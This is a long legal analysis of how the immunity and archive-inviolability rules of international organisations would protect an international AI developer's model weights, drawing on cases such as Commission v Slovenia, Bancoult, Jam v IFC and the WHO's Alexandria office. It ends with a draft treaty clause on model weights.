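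Storing uranium in several countries limits the loss from a seizure, because each store contains only part of the total. With complete copies of model weights, each additional host country increases the risk, because it could take the whole model.

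## The European Central Bank's files in Slovenia: are electronic records protected?

The IAEA never asked a court whether Iran had broken the rule that the agency's archives are inviolable. The fullest judgment on electronic records arose instead from a criminal investigation in Slovenia. The country had restructured a bank in 2013, and police later suspected staff of the central bank, Banka Slovenije, including the governor, of abusing their powers in the process.

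Like the head of every euro country's central bank, the governor sat on the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets monetary policy for the euro area. His computers therefore held ECB records mixed with national ones. The ECB is an EU institution, and the EU's protocol on privileges and immunities makes the Union's archives inviolable but does not define "archives".

### The search in Ljubljana

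The Court of Justice of the European Union described the events in *European Commission v Republic of Slovenia* (2020). The Slovenian authorities began asking the country's central bank for documents in February 2015. The bank gave them some that were unrelated to the euro, but the authorities thought it was withholding others. On 6 July 2016 they searched the bank under two orders from a Ljubljana court. They took paper files, computers and data from its server, including all the emails sent from the governor's account and every electronic document on his desktop and laptop from 2012 to 2014, whatever its subject.

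Slovenia's central bank objected during the search that some of the material belonged to the ECB's archives, but the police carried on without contacting the ECB. The ECB's president protested the same day. The authorities replied that they would consider objections only after they had received the documents.

Three weeks later the ECB proposed that the two sides agree on a way to identify its documents and keep them from the investigators while it decided whether to waive protection. The prosecutor-general called this interference in his investigation. In August he told the police not to examine the files until he had settled how to cooperate with the ECB, but in November investigators began copying the electronic data despite the objections of an ECB representative who was present. The ECB also lost in four Slovenian courts, one of which held that the files were not ECB archives.

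The police had finished examining the files by June 2018. The European Commission sued Slovenia in April 2019, and the Court gave judgment on 17 December 2020, almost four and a half years after the search.

### Why the Court ruled against Slovenia

Slovenia argued that archives are inviolable only while the organisation owns or holds them. It said that under international law, a document an embassy sends to a third party is no longer part of the embassy's archives, and that the ECB therefore had no archives in Ljubljana. It also argued that the opposite rule would be absurd, because every minister who attends EU meetings would have EU archives on their computer.

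The Court defined archives as all documents, of any date, type or medium, that EU bodies or their representatives produce or receive in their work and that relate to that work. Zieliński calls this definition very broad in *Inviolability of the archives of the European Central Bank*. The Court also reasoned that archives do not have to be on EU premises, because the protocol already protects the premises and its article on archives would otherwise add nothing.

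The Court held that a national bank's copies counted as ECB files because of how the euro's central banks work. The national banks' governors take ECB decisions together and their banks carry them out, so documents constantly pass between the ECB and the national banks. The national banks were therefore not "third parties" to the ECB. The Court dismissed the example of the ministers because its ruling depended on this unusually close relationship.

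Slovenia also argued that nobody had shown any harm to the ECB's work. The Court held that no proof of harm was needed, because taking the documents without consent was itself the breach. The ECB also did not have to label its files or store them separately. The Commission admitted that it did not know which of the seized documents belonged to the ECB, but the Court inferred that some of them must have belonged to it, since the police had taken three years of a governor's files. Slovenia had not claimed otherwise.

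Slovenia's most serious objection was that if police must ask the ECB before they search a governor's office, they have to warn an institution on whose council he sits. The Court accepted that this could sometimes damage a criminal investigation, but surprise did not matter here because the authorities had been asking the bank for information for more than a year.

The Court said that investigators can ask the institution to waive protection and, if it refuses, ask the EU's courts to order access. They may still seize documents that are not EU archives. The judgment does not explain how officers can tell, before opening a laptop, which of its files are EU archives.

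Slovenia also broke its duty of "sincere cooperation" after the search. The Court held that it should have let the ECB identify its documents among the seized files and then returned them to the central bank. Keeping the files confidential did not excuse Slovenia. The ECB took eight months to send its criteria for identifying the documents and had no convincing explanation, but this did not excuse Slovenia either, because the authorities did nothing useful with the criteria when they arrived.

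The judgment declared the two breaches and ordered Slovenia to pay the Commission's costs. If a state does not comply, the Commission can bring a new case and ask for fines. A former advocate general at the Court thought these might reach €100 million, according to The Slovenia Times' *EU court rules Slovenia breached inviolability of ECB archives*. Slovenia's justice ministry expected little effect on the criminal case, because prosecutors could still use documents unrelated to the ECB. An association of small shareholders, who had lost their investments in the bank rescues, complained that they could no longer get key evidence.

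The judgment is strong authority that electronic files count as archives. Outside the EU, it is weaker authority on files that third parties hold, because the Court declined to take its definition of archives from international law, where Slovenia's argument about such files has much more support.

### Papers that leave the organisation

Two English cases show how a court may treat documents that have left an organisation or an embassy. The International Tin Council, a body of states, tried to support the price of tin until its money ran out in 1985. Traders then sued each other over their losses and wanted to use the Council's papers as evidence. British law gave the Council's archives the same inviolability as an embassy's. According to a case note on *Shearson Lehman Brothers Inc v Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd*, the Council objected to the use of documents that outsiders had stolen, copied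 illicitly or obtained by bribing or deceiving its staff.

The House of Lords, then the highest British court, gave the Council part of what it wanted. The judges held that a court must refuse a document if the person who received it knew that it had left the archives without authority. Otherwise the court would be helping to violate the privacy that inviolability is meant to protect. But a document stopped being part of the archives when an officer of the Council with real or apparent authority handed it over. This applied even to papers passed to member states, because the Council was a legal person separate from its members.

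The European judges treated national central banks as insiders, whereas the British judges treated the Tin Council's member governments as outsiders. An AI developer's members would be more like the Tin Council's, because finance or defence ministries do not normally run an international organisation's daily work under its instructions. A technical report that the developer sent to nine governments would therefore probably lose its protection in all nine countries, unless the treaty provided otherwise.

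The other case concerned a leaked diplomatic cable. Britain removed the inhabitants of the Chagos Islands in the early 1970s, and in 2010 it created a marine reserve there. Olivier Bancoult, who led a group of the exiles, argued that the real aim was to stop them from returning. His main evidence was a cable from the American embassy in London about a meeting with British officials, which WikiLeaks had obtained and newspapers had published. The government replied that the cable was part of the embassy's inviolable archives.

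The UK Supreme Court, in *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018), held that Bancoult could use the cable, although he lost the case on other grounds. The embassy had sent the cable to Washington and elsewhere, and nobody had shown that the leak came from the embassy's own files. In any case, the cable was already public, so it was no longer confidential. Lord Sumption limited this second reason to documents that are freely available to anyone. A document that has reached only a few people, or that takes real effort to find, stays protected.

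Lord Sumption also said that electronic files belong to an embassy's archives, wherever they are stored, if its staff control access to them, either directly or through the terms on which they sent the files to another part of their government. If courts applied the same test to international organisations, an AI developer could share a file with a member and keep it protected by attaching strict conditions.

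The judges left one exception open. In the 1940s a Canadian court let prosecutors use papers that a defector had taken from the Soviet embassy, partly reasoning that a state may protect itself. Lord Mance called that decision controversial but accepted that "extraordinary circumstances" might justify using protected documents. A government that feared a powerful AI model could easily argue that its circumstances were extraordinary.

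### Data embassies

States have begun to sign agreements on data embassies, which are computers that one state keeps in another and that the host promises to treat as inviolable. Estonia, which suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, made such an agreement with Luxembourg in June 2017. The site holds copies of Estonia's land, population and business registers, among other records, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026). Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* reports that Estonia wanted a treaty because it did not want to be the first to test in court whether the ordinary rules on embassies cover servers.

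The agreement between Luxembourg and Estonia, printed in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (2017), avoids the argument that Slovenia raised. Under Article 6, "all data and information systems" that Estonia stores on the premises count as its archives, so a database is covered whether or not it is a document. Estonia's equipment is immune from every form of legal process. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's approval, which the agreement presumes only in a fire or another emergency that needs immediate protective measures. Luxembourg must guard the site as well as its own. The agreement has no general security clause like the one in CERN's agreement with Switzerland.

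Either state can end the agreement on 24 months' notice, but Luxembourg may then hand the data only to Estonia's authorised representative. If Luxembourg cannot tell who that is, it must protect the data as it protects its own archives until a legal representative appears. An AI developer would need a similar rule in case its members disagreed about who was in charge.

Luxembourg's government explained to its parliament that Estonia's data centre is not legally an embassy and that nobody who works there has personal immunity. The agreement applies international and EU law, supplemented by Luxembourg's. An Estonian official therefore overstated the legal position when he or she told Euronews (2019) that the site is "our territory, our jurisdiction". Luxembourg's promises are also easy to keep, because it has little use for a copy of Estonia's land register.

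Other governments want to extend the idea from storing records to running AI systems. In May 2026 the World Economic Forum and the consulting firm Bain published a framework for such sites in *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty*, covering political commitment, legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operational rules. The framework is not binding, but several of its suggestions would help an AI developer. It suggests that guests be able to encrypt everything without giving any intermediary a key, that operators log every request for access by the host, and that guests be able to move their data and work elsewhere. It also suggests protecting guests against a host that takes back computing capacity when its own demand rises.

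Under the framework, the legal basis can be either a treaty, like Estonia's, or a law that the host passes by itself. Bahrain has a law that lets foreign law govern data in approved cloud centres, and Saudi Arabia has drafted a broader one. A national law is quicker to make, but the host's parliament can repeal it without the guest's consent, so it is a poor basis for storing anything the host may later want.

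### Are model weights archives, documents or property?

No court seems to have decided how these rules apply to model weights. Most treaties on immunity use terms that predate electronic records. Under the UN's 1946 convention, the organisation's archives and "in general all documents belonging to it or held by it" are inviolable. A separate section protects its property and assets from seizure and "any other form of interference".

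Model weights are probably archives. They are a file that the developer produces in its work, and the European Court's definition covers documents of any type in any medium. The UK Supreme Court quoted with approval a scholar's view that archives include all physical items that store information. A government could object that people do not read weights, and that a trained model is more like a machine than a record. The objection has some force, because the rule traditionally aims to keep communications private. But weights are information, their value depends on secrecy, and losing them would damage the developer's work far more than losing its letters. A court that considers the immunity's purpose should protect them.

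Whether model weights count as "documents" matters most when a clause is worded narrowly, such as one that lists correspondence, manuscripts and photographs. The broader wording of CERN's 2004 protocol would avoid the problem.

The property rules would prohibit the host from confiscating the developer's servers, which are clearly property, but they may not prohibit an official from copying the files on them. Copying leaves the original in place, and courts in several countries, including England, are reluctant to treat pure information as property. The developer could argue that copying is a "form of interference" with its property, but it would have a stronger argument under the archives rule, which protects a file's contents as well as the object that stores it.

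A developer needs both rules because a government could harm it by copying its model weights without removing any equipment, or by seizing its machines without reading the files on them.

### One model in four places

Suppose nine states create an AI developer by a treaty that uses the UN's wording, and one of them signs a headquarters agreement with it. The developer trains a model and keeps a complete copy in its own data centre in the host state.

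This is the best-protected copy. The host may not enter the building, seize the machines or copy the weights without consent, and the developer would not have to prove that a seizure had harmed it. A security clause like Switzerland's may let officials in, but would hardly justify copying files. The law cannot stop a host that is willing to break its obligations, or undo the breach. Slovenian police had finished with the ECB's files two and a half years before the Court ruled, and copying a model's weights takes hours. An intelligence service could also break in over the network, and the developer might never prove who had done it.

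The developer rents computers from a commercial cloud company in another member state and puts a copy there to serve users. Police with a warrant may enter the building, since the company owns it, but they may not take the developer's files, because the treaty protects archives wherever they are. This protection is stronger if the developer alone holds the encryption keys and its contract forbids the company from looking at the files, because the developer then controls access in the sense of the *Bancoult* test.

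Officers investigating another of the cloud company's customers for fraud may accidentally seize servers that hold the developer's weights. The cloud company's home government is a bigger problem. American law, for instance, can require American cloud companies to hand over data they store abroad, and a government that is not a member has made no promises to the developer. Encryption protects a stored copy of the weights from such an order much better than a copy being used to answer users' questions.

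The developer also encrypts a backup and splits the key among the nine governments so that any six can unlock it, much as Forethought proposes for the weights. Each government's share is a string of numbers that is useless alone. On the European Court's definition, the share is part of the developer's archives, since the type of document does not matter and nobody has to show that disclosure would do harm. On the House of Lords' reasoning, however, the share may have left the archives when it reached the member government, because the developer gave it on purpose and a member government is an outsider.

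If so, a court in that country could order the ministry to hand over its share. The *Bancoult* test helps if the developer sent the share on strict written terms. Storing the share with an official who works for the developer in each capital would be safer, because no outsider would hold it. Even perfectly worded law cannot prevent six governments from combining their shares without the other three knowing.

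If an engineer copies the weights onto a drive and sells it, the stolen copy is still part of the archives. Police in a member state who find the drive should return it without studying it, and the state's courts should refuse to let the buyer use it as evidence. But the House of Lords protected stolen papers only against people who knew that the seller had no authority, so the protection might not apply against a buyer who had good reason to think the sale was genuine. The treaty does not protect the copy against a buyer in a non-member state.

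If the thief posts the weights online, they seem to lose their inviolability altogether under *Bancoult*. That reasoning suits a cable, whose secret is gone once everyone can read it, better than it suits weights. Few of the people who download a very large model can afford to run it at scale, so a government that can would gain an advantage that publication had not given to everyone. An English court might still follow *Bancoult*, since it would have no other precedent.

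### A clause for model weights

The founders could close most of these gaps by writing a clause into the treaty that names model weights and does not rely on a court to stretch older words:

1. The organisation's archives include every model it trains, finished or not, and any part, copy, modified version or encrypted share of one. They also include the code, data and keys that someone would need to run or rebuild it.
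2. The archives are inviolable wherever they are and whoever holds them, including a company or a member government. Sharing a copy does not end this protection. Only a written waiver does, and for model weights it needs the consent of two-thirds of the members, counted one vote each.
3. No member may seize, copy, run, alter or decrypt the archives without a waiver, in person or over a network, or order anyone else to do so. A member's right to act for its own security never includes a right to copy or remove a model.
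4. A member that holds a share keeps it for the organisation, apart from its own files, and follows the organisation's instructions about it. Its courts may not order its release.
5. A member that finds a stolen copy tells the organisation at once, stops others from copying it and returns it. If the copy is already public, the member may study it only to protect people, and shares what it learns with the organisation.
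6. If investigators need other records as evidence, the organisation preserves them and answers within 14 days. If it refuses, an independent arbitrator decides within another 14 days. If officials have already taken files, they keep them sealed until the organisation has identified its own.
7. Each member makes these rules binding on its courts, its police and the companies under its law.

The second rule counts members rather than shares because a host with a majority of the votes could otherwise waive the protection for itself. The fifth rule lets governments study a public copy because criminals could study it too, and a member that did not would be less able to defend its people.

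The sixth rule addresses Slovenia's complaint that inviolability can shelter suspects. A prosecutor investigating bribery needs an engineer's emails, not the model, so the developer can release the emails without risking its main secret. The sealing rule follows the procedure the ECB proposed three weeks after the search. It delays investigators somewhat but lets them secure the evidence first, which largely answers the argument about surprise.

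Without the arbitrator, the developer would depend on the courts of the state that had taken its files. Every Slovenian court that considered the ECB's objections rejected them, and the ECB prevailed only because Slovenia, as an EU member, had accepted the jurisdiction of a higher court. The arbitrator should therefore also have the power to order officials to stop copying files while a dispute is pending.

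## Jam v. International Finance Corporation: how national statutes limit immunity

Slovenian judges refused to protect the European Central Bank's files, and a higher court overruled them by applying a treaty. In American courts, most international organisations rely instead on a 1945 statute, and the President can withdraw its protection by executive order. This statute would be particularly important for the AI developer in Forethought's plan, which would put half of the developer's computing in the United States.

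### The Act of 1945

The International Organizations Immunities Act, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, sets two conditions for covering an organisation. The United States must take part in it under a treaty, or under an Act of Congress that authorises or funds its participation, and the President must designate it by executive order. Congress can also extend the Act to bodies that the United States has not joined. It did so for the European Space Agency's predecessor in 1966 and for the European Central Bank in 2002 (U.S. Code, *Privileges and Immunities of International Organizations*, 2016). An international AI developer that the United States had not joined would need a similar law to be covered.

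The Act protects a designated organisation in two ways:

- **Lawsuits.** The organisation and its property have "the same immunity from suit and every form of judicial process" as foreign governments, unless it expressly waives that immunity.
- **Searches.** Its property is immune from search and confiscation, wherever it is and whoever holds it, and its archives are inviolable. This clause does not refer to foreign governments.

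The Act also covers staff whom the Secretary of State has accepted, but only for their official acts. Under the U.S. Code's *Privileges, exemptions, and immunities of international organizations*, the Secretary can decide that an employee's presence is "not desirable". The employee then has a reasonable time to leave the country before losing the Act's protection.

The President can withhold any of these protections, attach conditions to them, or cancel the designation because of abuse "or for any other reason". When Ronald Reagan designated Interpol in 1983, he left out the clause on searches and archives, which Barack Obama added in 2009. Presidents have cancelled eleven designations, mostly of bodies that had closed or changed their form, such as the refugee organisation of the 1940s. None of these cancellations appears to have been a punishment, though the Act would allow a President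 to cancel a designation for that reason.

### A coal plant in Gujarat

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the arm of the World Bank that lends to private companies, has 185 member states and is based in Washington. In the late 2000s it lent $450 million to Coastal Gujarat Power, an Indian company, to help build the Tata Mundra coal-fired power station. EarthRights' *Budha Ismail Jam et al v. IFC*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers, states that the IFC considered the project "high risk" from the start. The loan required the company to protect local people from pollution. According to a case note, *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), the IFC's ombudsman found that the company had not met its obligations and that the IFC had not supervised it adequately.

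In 2015 local farmers and fishermen sued the IFC in Washington, alleging that the plant had contaminated their land, air and water. They could not sue it in India, where it had immunity. The American courts at first dismissed the case, following a 1998 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington that the Act gave organisations the immunity foreign governments had in 1945, which was close to absolute.

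The rules for foreign governments had changed since then. In 1952 the State Department adopted the "restrictive" theory, under which a foreign state is immune for its sovereign acts but not for its commercial ones. Congress wrote this theory into the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976. The case therefore depended on whether "the same immunity" meant the immunity of 1945 or the immunity foreign governments have now.

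On 27 February 2019 the Supreme Court ruled, by seven votes to one, that the International Organizations Immunities Act gives the organisations it covers the immunity foreign governments have now, not the immunity those governments had when the Act was passed in 1945. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the wording makes the two kinds of immunity "continuously equivalent". He reasoned that when a statute refers to a general body of law, it normally adopts that law as it stands when a dispute arises. The Act's history also supports this reading. The House of Representatives had passed a version that expressly gave organisations absolute immunity, and the Senate removed those words.

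The IFC's functional necessity argument was that courts give foreign governments immunity out of respect for them as equals, but give it to international organisations so that one member's judges cannot interfere with work that all the members share. Perkins and Pei (2019), in *Jam v. International Finance Corp*, report that the majority thought the statute's text clear enough to decide the case without this argument. The two lawyers, whose firm represented the bank in the 1998 case, called the decision a "sea change".

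Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, pointing out that Congress had passed the Act to attract organisations to the United States and that the core work of some organisations, such as lending, is arguably commercial. The majority called such concerns "inflated", partly because a lawsuit must also have a close enough connection with the United States.

### Why the fishermen still lost

The case went back to the trial court, which dismissed it again in 2020. Judge Rogers (2021) explained in *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* why the appeals court agreed. The commercial exception applies only if a lawsuit is "based upon" commercial activity with a link to the United States. Judges decide what a lawsuit is based upon by identifying its core, or gravamen.

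The appeals court followed a 2015 Supreme Court decision about a woman who bought a European rail pass from an American travel agent and was injured at an Austrian station. The sale itself did not wrong her, so her suit was based on what happened in Austria. Similarly, the IFC's decisions in Washington would have harmed nobody if the plant had not polluted Gujarat.

The plaintiffs replied that judges should look only at the IFC's own conduct, all of which took place in Washington. The court disagreed because they were suing the IFC for enabling another company's conduct or failing to supervise it. On 25 April 2022, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*. After seven years of litigation, no court had ruled on whether the IFC had been negligent.

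### What the ruling left untouched

The Supreme Court described the Act's immunities as default rules, which an organisation's founding treaty can replace. The International Monetary Fund's founding treaty gives it absolute immunity from suit, and Congress has put that clause into American law. The UN's 1946 convention likewise takes precedence over the Act.

An AI developer's founders could therefore write absolute immunity into their treaty, but that might not be enough in an American court. Perkins and Pei warn that many treaties are not "self-executing", meaning that American judges cannot apply them until Congress passes a law. Without such a law, the developer might have to rely on the Act alone.

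*Jam* also did not change the clause on searches and archives. Since that clause does not refer to foreign governments, the commercial exception does not limit it. American courts normally let each side demand the other's internal documents, and a plaintiff might ask to inspect the model or its training records. If model weights count as archives, the developer could refuse to hand them over even in a case the court was entitled to hear. A judge could not easily compel it, though the refusal might weaken its defence.

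There are two gaps in this protection. First, the search clause forbids confiscation but does not mention seizure by a creditor who has won a judgment. Such a seizure is a form of "judicial process", so the rules for foreign governments probably apply. Those rules sometimes let creditors take property used for business in the United States. Second, the President has power over the whole Act. If the developer's protection from search in American law came only from its designation, an executive order could end that protection just before a search, whatever the United States had promised by treaty.

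### The Board of Peace and the 66 withdrawals

Donald Trump's use of these powers shows how quickly an organisation's position can change. *Designating the Board of Peace as a Public International Organization* (White House, 2026), dated 16 January, gave the Act's full protection to a body his administration had created to carry out peace-building in Gaza and elsewhere. He signed its charter six days later in Davos. The charter names him chairman for an indefinite term, which can continue after he leaves office.

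Just Security's *Some Questions About Trump’s Executive Order Granting Privileges and Immunities* (2026) argues that the order probably does not meet the Act's conditions. Trump did not send the charter to the Senate, as a treaty would require, and no Act of Congress seems to mention the Board. Executive orders of this kind usually cite the law that authorised American participation, and the 2007 order for ITER cited two such laws. Anyone who sues the Board could ask a court to decide whether its immunity is valid.

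If the United States joined an AI developer by presidential signature alone, to save time, the developer would have the same weakness. *Just Security* also doubts that the usual reasons for immunity apply as strongly to a body that one private person controls. A court or Congress might have similar doubts about a developer in which one state held 52% of the votes.

The United States has also been leaving international organisations. After a review that Trump ordered in February 2025, the White House's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* directed the government on 7 January 2026 to withdraw from a list of them. Karsu's *United States Announces Withdrawal from 66 International Organizations* (2026) notes that reviews of others were continuing.

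The United States can leave an organisation without cancelling its designation. But the Act defines an international organisation as one in which the United States takes part, so it is doubtful whether a designation outlasts American membership. Congress seems to have recognised this problem. After the United States left the International Labour Organization in 1977, Congress passed a law allowing the Act's protections to continue, and in 1998 it did the same for the UN Industrial Development Organization. A developer with data centres in the United States should ask for such a law at the start, because after a withdrawal it would need help from a government that had just chosen to leave.

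### Is selling access to a model commercial?

In American law, selling access to a model is almost certainly commercial. Under the 1976 statute, judges must consider the nature of an activity and disregard its purpose. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Is Buying Fighter Jets a Commercial Activity?*, the Supreme Court held in 1992 that a government acts commercially when it behaves "in the manner of a private player" in a market instead of regulating it. Buying boots or bullets for an army is commercial on this test, because companies also buy goods under contract. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell access to models, so an international developer that did the same would be engaged in commercial activity, even if it spent all the income on safety research.

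Licensing would probably count as commercial activity too. Crowell & Moring's *Foreign Patentee's Licensing Efforts Satisfy "Commercial Activity" Exception* describes a case in which CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, offered patent licences to American companies. The companies asked a court to declare that they were not infringing the patent. CSIRO argued that the exception applied only if the talks had produced a signed contract, but the appeals court held that trying to earn royalties was itself commercial. On this reasoning, even failed licence negotiations could expose the laboratory that Petropoulos and colleagues propose to a lawsuit.

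Purchases also count as commercial activity. In 2008 a New Jersey software company sued the European Space Agency over its contracts. The agency claimed absolute immunity, but in a 2010 opinion by Judge Sloviter, the appeals court applied the rules for foreign states and let the case continue. An international AI developer could expect similar claims from suppliers of chips, electricity and software.

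The developer would remain immune for some of its other work. Under Forethought's draft, members would need the organisation's approval for very large training runs. Refusing approval would count as regulating a market, so a company could not sue over it. Work for members' armed forces is harder to classify. A federal appeals court has held that buying fighter jets was not commercial, a ruling that the Transnational Litigation Blog's contributor thinks is wrong.

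Authors whose books the developer used for training might also sue. Their complaint would be mainly about the copying, so its location would matter a great deal. If the developer copied the books in Virginia in order to sell a model, the exception would probably apply. If it copied them in France, the authors would have to show that the copying had a direct effect in the United States.

### A customer in California

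Suppose nine states, including the United States, found an AI developer, and the President designates the developer under the Act. Its treaty adds nothing to the Act's rules on lawsuits. A dental supply wholesaler in Fresno pays for access to the developer's model and lets the model manage its orders. The model cancels good contracts and deletes the order records, which costs the wholesaler $3 million. The wholesaler sues for breach of contract and negligence.

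If the model was running in a data centre in Oregon, the developer is unlikely to have immunity, because it sold the service in the United States and both the failure and the resulting harm occurred there.

The result is less obvious if the model was running in the Netherlands. The developer could argue that selling access, like selling the rail pass, did no harm, and that the fault lay in how it had trained and run the model abroad. This might defeat an argument based on the sale, but the exception also covers some acts outside the United States. Under the test in the appeals court's opinion reprinted in Wye Oak (2025), a contractor's suit against Iraq, the act must have taken place abroad, in connection with commercial activity, and must have caused a direct effect in the United States. The wholesaler could probably show all of this, because it lost its records and its money in Fresno.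 The Indian plaintiffs did not rely on this rule, and their injuries were in India.

The developer would be in a stronger position if the victim were not a customer. If a criminal in Romania used the model to empty a Fresno pensioner's bank account, a court might decide that the theft was the core of the case, much as the judges in *Jam* focused on the company running the plant rather than the IFC. The loss would also depend on the criminal's choice, so the effect may not be "direct".

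A hospital in India would probably have the least chance of suing successfully. If a model trained in Oregon harmed it in India, *Jam* suggests that American courts would dismiss its claim, even if the developer had made every careless decision in the United States. If India were a member and had granted the developer immunity, the hospital could not sue there either.

The developer could change these results through its treaty or its contracts. A treaty immunity clause like the International Monetary Fund's, backed by a law, would end the wholesaler's case at once. A standard contract requiring arbitration would move the dispute out of court but still let the wholesaler bring a claim. If the United States had not joined and Congress had not extended the Act, the developer would have to defend itself much like any foreign company. It might argue that it was an agency of its member governments,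 but the same commercial exception would apply.

### The same claim in other countries

Unlike the United States, most other likely hosts do not tie an organisation's immunity to that of foreign states. Their courts look mainly at the agreement or order that grants the immunity.

| Host | Legal basis | Who grants | Who can revoke | Exceptions | If a treaty was never put into national law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
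| United States | 1945 Act; some treaties | President, if a treaty or Congress approves participation | President, for any reason | Commercial activity and others that apply to foreign states; waiver | Court applies it only if self-executing |
| United Kingdom | International Organisations Act 1968 | Government, by an order that both houses of parliament approve | Government, by another order | Listed in each order, often road accidents and arbitration awards | Court grants no immunity under it |
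| Switzerland | Host State Act 2007; headquarters agreements | Federal Council | Federal Council, within the terms of any agreement | Listed in each agreement | Court applies a ratified treaty directly if it is clear enough |
| France | Treaties and headquarters agreements | Government, usually with parliament's approval | Government, by ending the agreement on its terms | Listed in each agreement | Court applies it directly once ratified and published |
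| Netherlands | Treaties and headquarters agreements | Government, with parliament's approval | Government, by ending the agreement on its terms | Listed in each agreement; disputes unrelated to the organisation's tasks | Court applies it directly once published, and may grant immunity from custom without one |
| Singapore | International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) Act 1948 | Government, by order | Government, by another order | Listed in each order | Court grants no immunity under it |
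| China | Treaties and headquarters agreements | Government; the legislature ratifies major treaties | Government, by ending the agreement on its terms | Listed in each agreement | Unclear, because the constitution does not rank treaties |

A British customer with the wholesaler's complaint would probably do worse in London, because British orders often protect an organisation's official activities. If the developer's treaty listed selling access to models among its tasks, the sale would be both commercial and official, and the developer would be immune under such an order. Founders who draft a long list of tasks to avoid the principle of speciality would also widen the developer's immunity. Singapore's system is similar, since its Act has British colonial origins. In both countries, the customer could sue if the government had never made an order.

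Dutch courts also tie immunity to an organisation's tasks. In 1985 the Dutch Supreme Court held that customary international law gives an organisation immunity in disputes closely connected with its work, even though the host agreement in that case was not yet in force. A Dutch customer would therefore face much the same difficulty as a British one, but a neighbour suing over a car accident would not.

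Switzerland gives the international organisations it hosts stronger protection. In *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v. CERN* (2021), a reported case from 1992, builders had taken a dispute over a construction contract to arbitration and then asked the Swiss federal court to annul the award. The court held that CERN was immune and declined to review the award, even though the contract was commercial. An AI developer with CERN's terms could expect Swiss courts to grant it the same immunity in disputes with its own builders and customers.

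In China, lower courts must consult the Supreme People's Court before they accept a civil case against a defendant with immunity. A customer's claim would therefore depend on a decision in Beijing before any judge heard evidence. China's 2023 law on foreign state immunity contains a commercial exception, but the law covers states, so it would not obviously help someone suing an international organisation in Shanghai.

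In the European countries, customers could also argue that the developer must offer them a reasonable alternative to the courts, as Waite and Kennedy did against the European Space Agency.

Between the American exception and near-total immunity, founders have other options. They could let customers and suppliers bring claims over sales and purchases, in court or in arbitration, while keeping weights, training data and safety decisions outside any court's jurisdiction. The IFC's founding treaty provides that "actions may be brought" against it, yet the American courts held that this did not waive its immunity from the fishermen's suit. A consent to be sued should therefore name the people and the kinds of claim it covers.

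The host states would also have to put these terms into national law before the developer moved in. In the United States, Congress would have to grant the protections directly by statute, because a President can cancel a designation without asking Congress or the other members.

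## The World Health Organization in Alexandria: breaches of host agreements and moving an organisation

A host state that has written an organisation's immunities into its national law may still break its promises, and the organisation may then want to leave. The leading authority on leaving concerns the World Health Organization's office in Alexandria, Egypt.

### A peace treaty and a health office

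The World Health Organization opened its Eastern Mediterranean office in Alexandria in July 1949, in a building that Egypt leased to it for a token rent. The WHO and Egypt signed a host agreement on 25 March 1951. In March 1979 Egypt made peace with Israel, and most Arab governments tried to isolate Egypt.

The International Court of Justice's *Interpretation of the Agreement of 25 March 1951* (1980) describes how the dispute reached the WHO in May 1979, when five governments asked to discuss moving the office to another Arab country. Egypt called the request "politically motivated". The United States warned that it might withdraw from the WHO if the organisation acted against Egypt, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *WHO Delays Actions on Arab Demands*. A year later the region's members voted 19 to 1 to recommend a move to Amman, in Jordan, with only Egypt against. On 19 May 1980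 seventeen Arab states announced a boycott of the office. The next day the WHO's assembly, acting on an American proposal, asked the Court for an advisory opinion before making a decision.

The assembly wanted to know whether Section 37 of the 1951 agreement applied to moving the office. Under that section, either side may ask for a revision, and if they cannot agree within a year, either may end the agreement on two years' notice. If the section applied, Egypt could count on keeping the office for about three years, but otherwise the assembly could perhaps remove it at once.

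Supporters of the move argued that the office already existed in 1949, so the 1951 agreement dealt only with its privileges. They also argued that to "revise" a treaty means to change parts of it. Opponents replied that the agreement had completed the office's establishment and that a revision could include termination. They traced the wording of the revision clause to earlier talks between Switzerland and the International Labour Organization. Switzerland had wanted a right to end their agreement and the organisation had not, so they agreed that either could end it, but only after negotiating.

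The Court did not choose between these readings. It reasoned that a host state and an organisation owe each other cooperation and good faith whatever Section 37 means. By twelve votes to one, it found that this required the WHO and Egypt to consult each other about the conditions of a move. If the WHO finally decided to go, they had to negotiate an orderly transfer that did as little harm as possible to the WHO's work and to Egypt's interests. The side that wanted the move also had to give reasonable notice. The Court added that an organisation may choose its seat, but that this power is no more absolute than a state's power to accept or refuse to host it.

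Judge Morozov dissented because he thought the Court had replaced the WHO's questions with its own and let itself be drawn into a political conflict. Oda (1980), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Oda*, agreed that any move should be orderly but thought the 1951 agreement did not govern it.

The Court ruled out an overnight removal but left the length of notice to the two parties, who would by then be in dispute. As pointers, it mentioned Section 37, other host agreements with notice periods of six months or a year, and the twelve months that the general law of treaties requires when a treaty does not fix a period. It also suggested that drafters should pay "closer attention" to such clauses. An organisation is easy to obstruct while it is moving, so the Court's most useful remark for a developer of AI models was that the WHO would need all its privileges and immunities until the move was complete.

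### The office stayed in Egypt

The Arab proposal failed. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *WHO Adopts Anti Israel Resolution* reported that members, especially African ones, were tiring of the campaign. But the boycott had disrupted the region's work. Its October 1983 meeting was the first in four years, and by 1984 the WHO was running an extension office in Amman for members to use.

The office did not leave Alexandria until 2000, when it moved to Cairo because plans to enlarge its building had fallen through. WHO (2022) reports that about a third of the office's locally recruited staff resigned instead of moving. The office is now preparing to move about 640 people, with the host's help, to Egypt's new capital 45 kilometres east of Cairo. WHO's *Progress report on the relocation of the Regional Office* (2025) puts the cost at about $10.8 million, with a likely overrun of 10 to 15%, and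 expects the old and new offices to run in parallel for 12 to 18 months.

### A vague statute and the PLO mission

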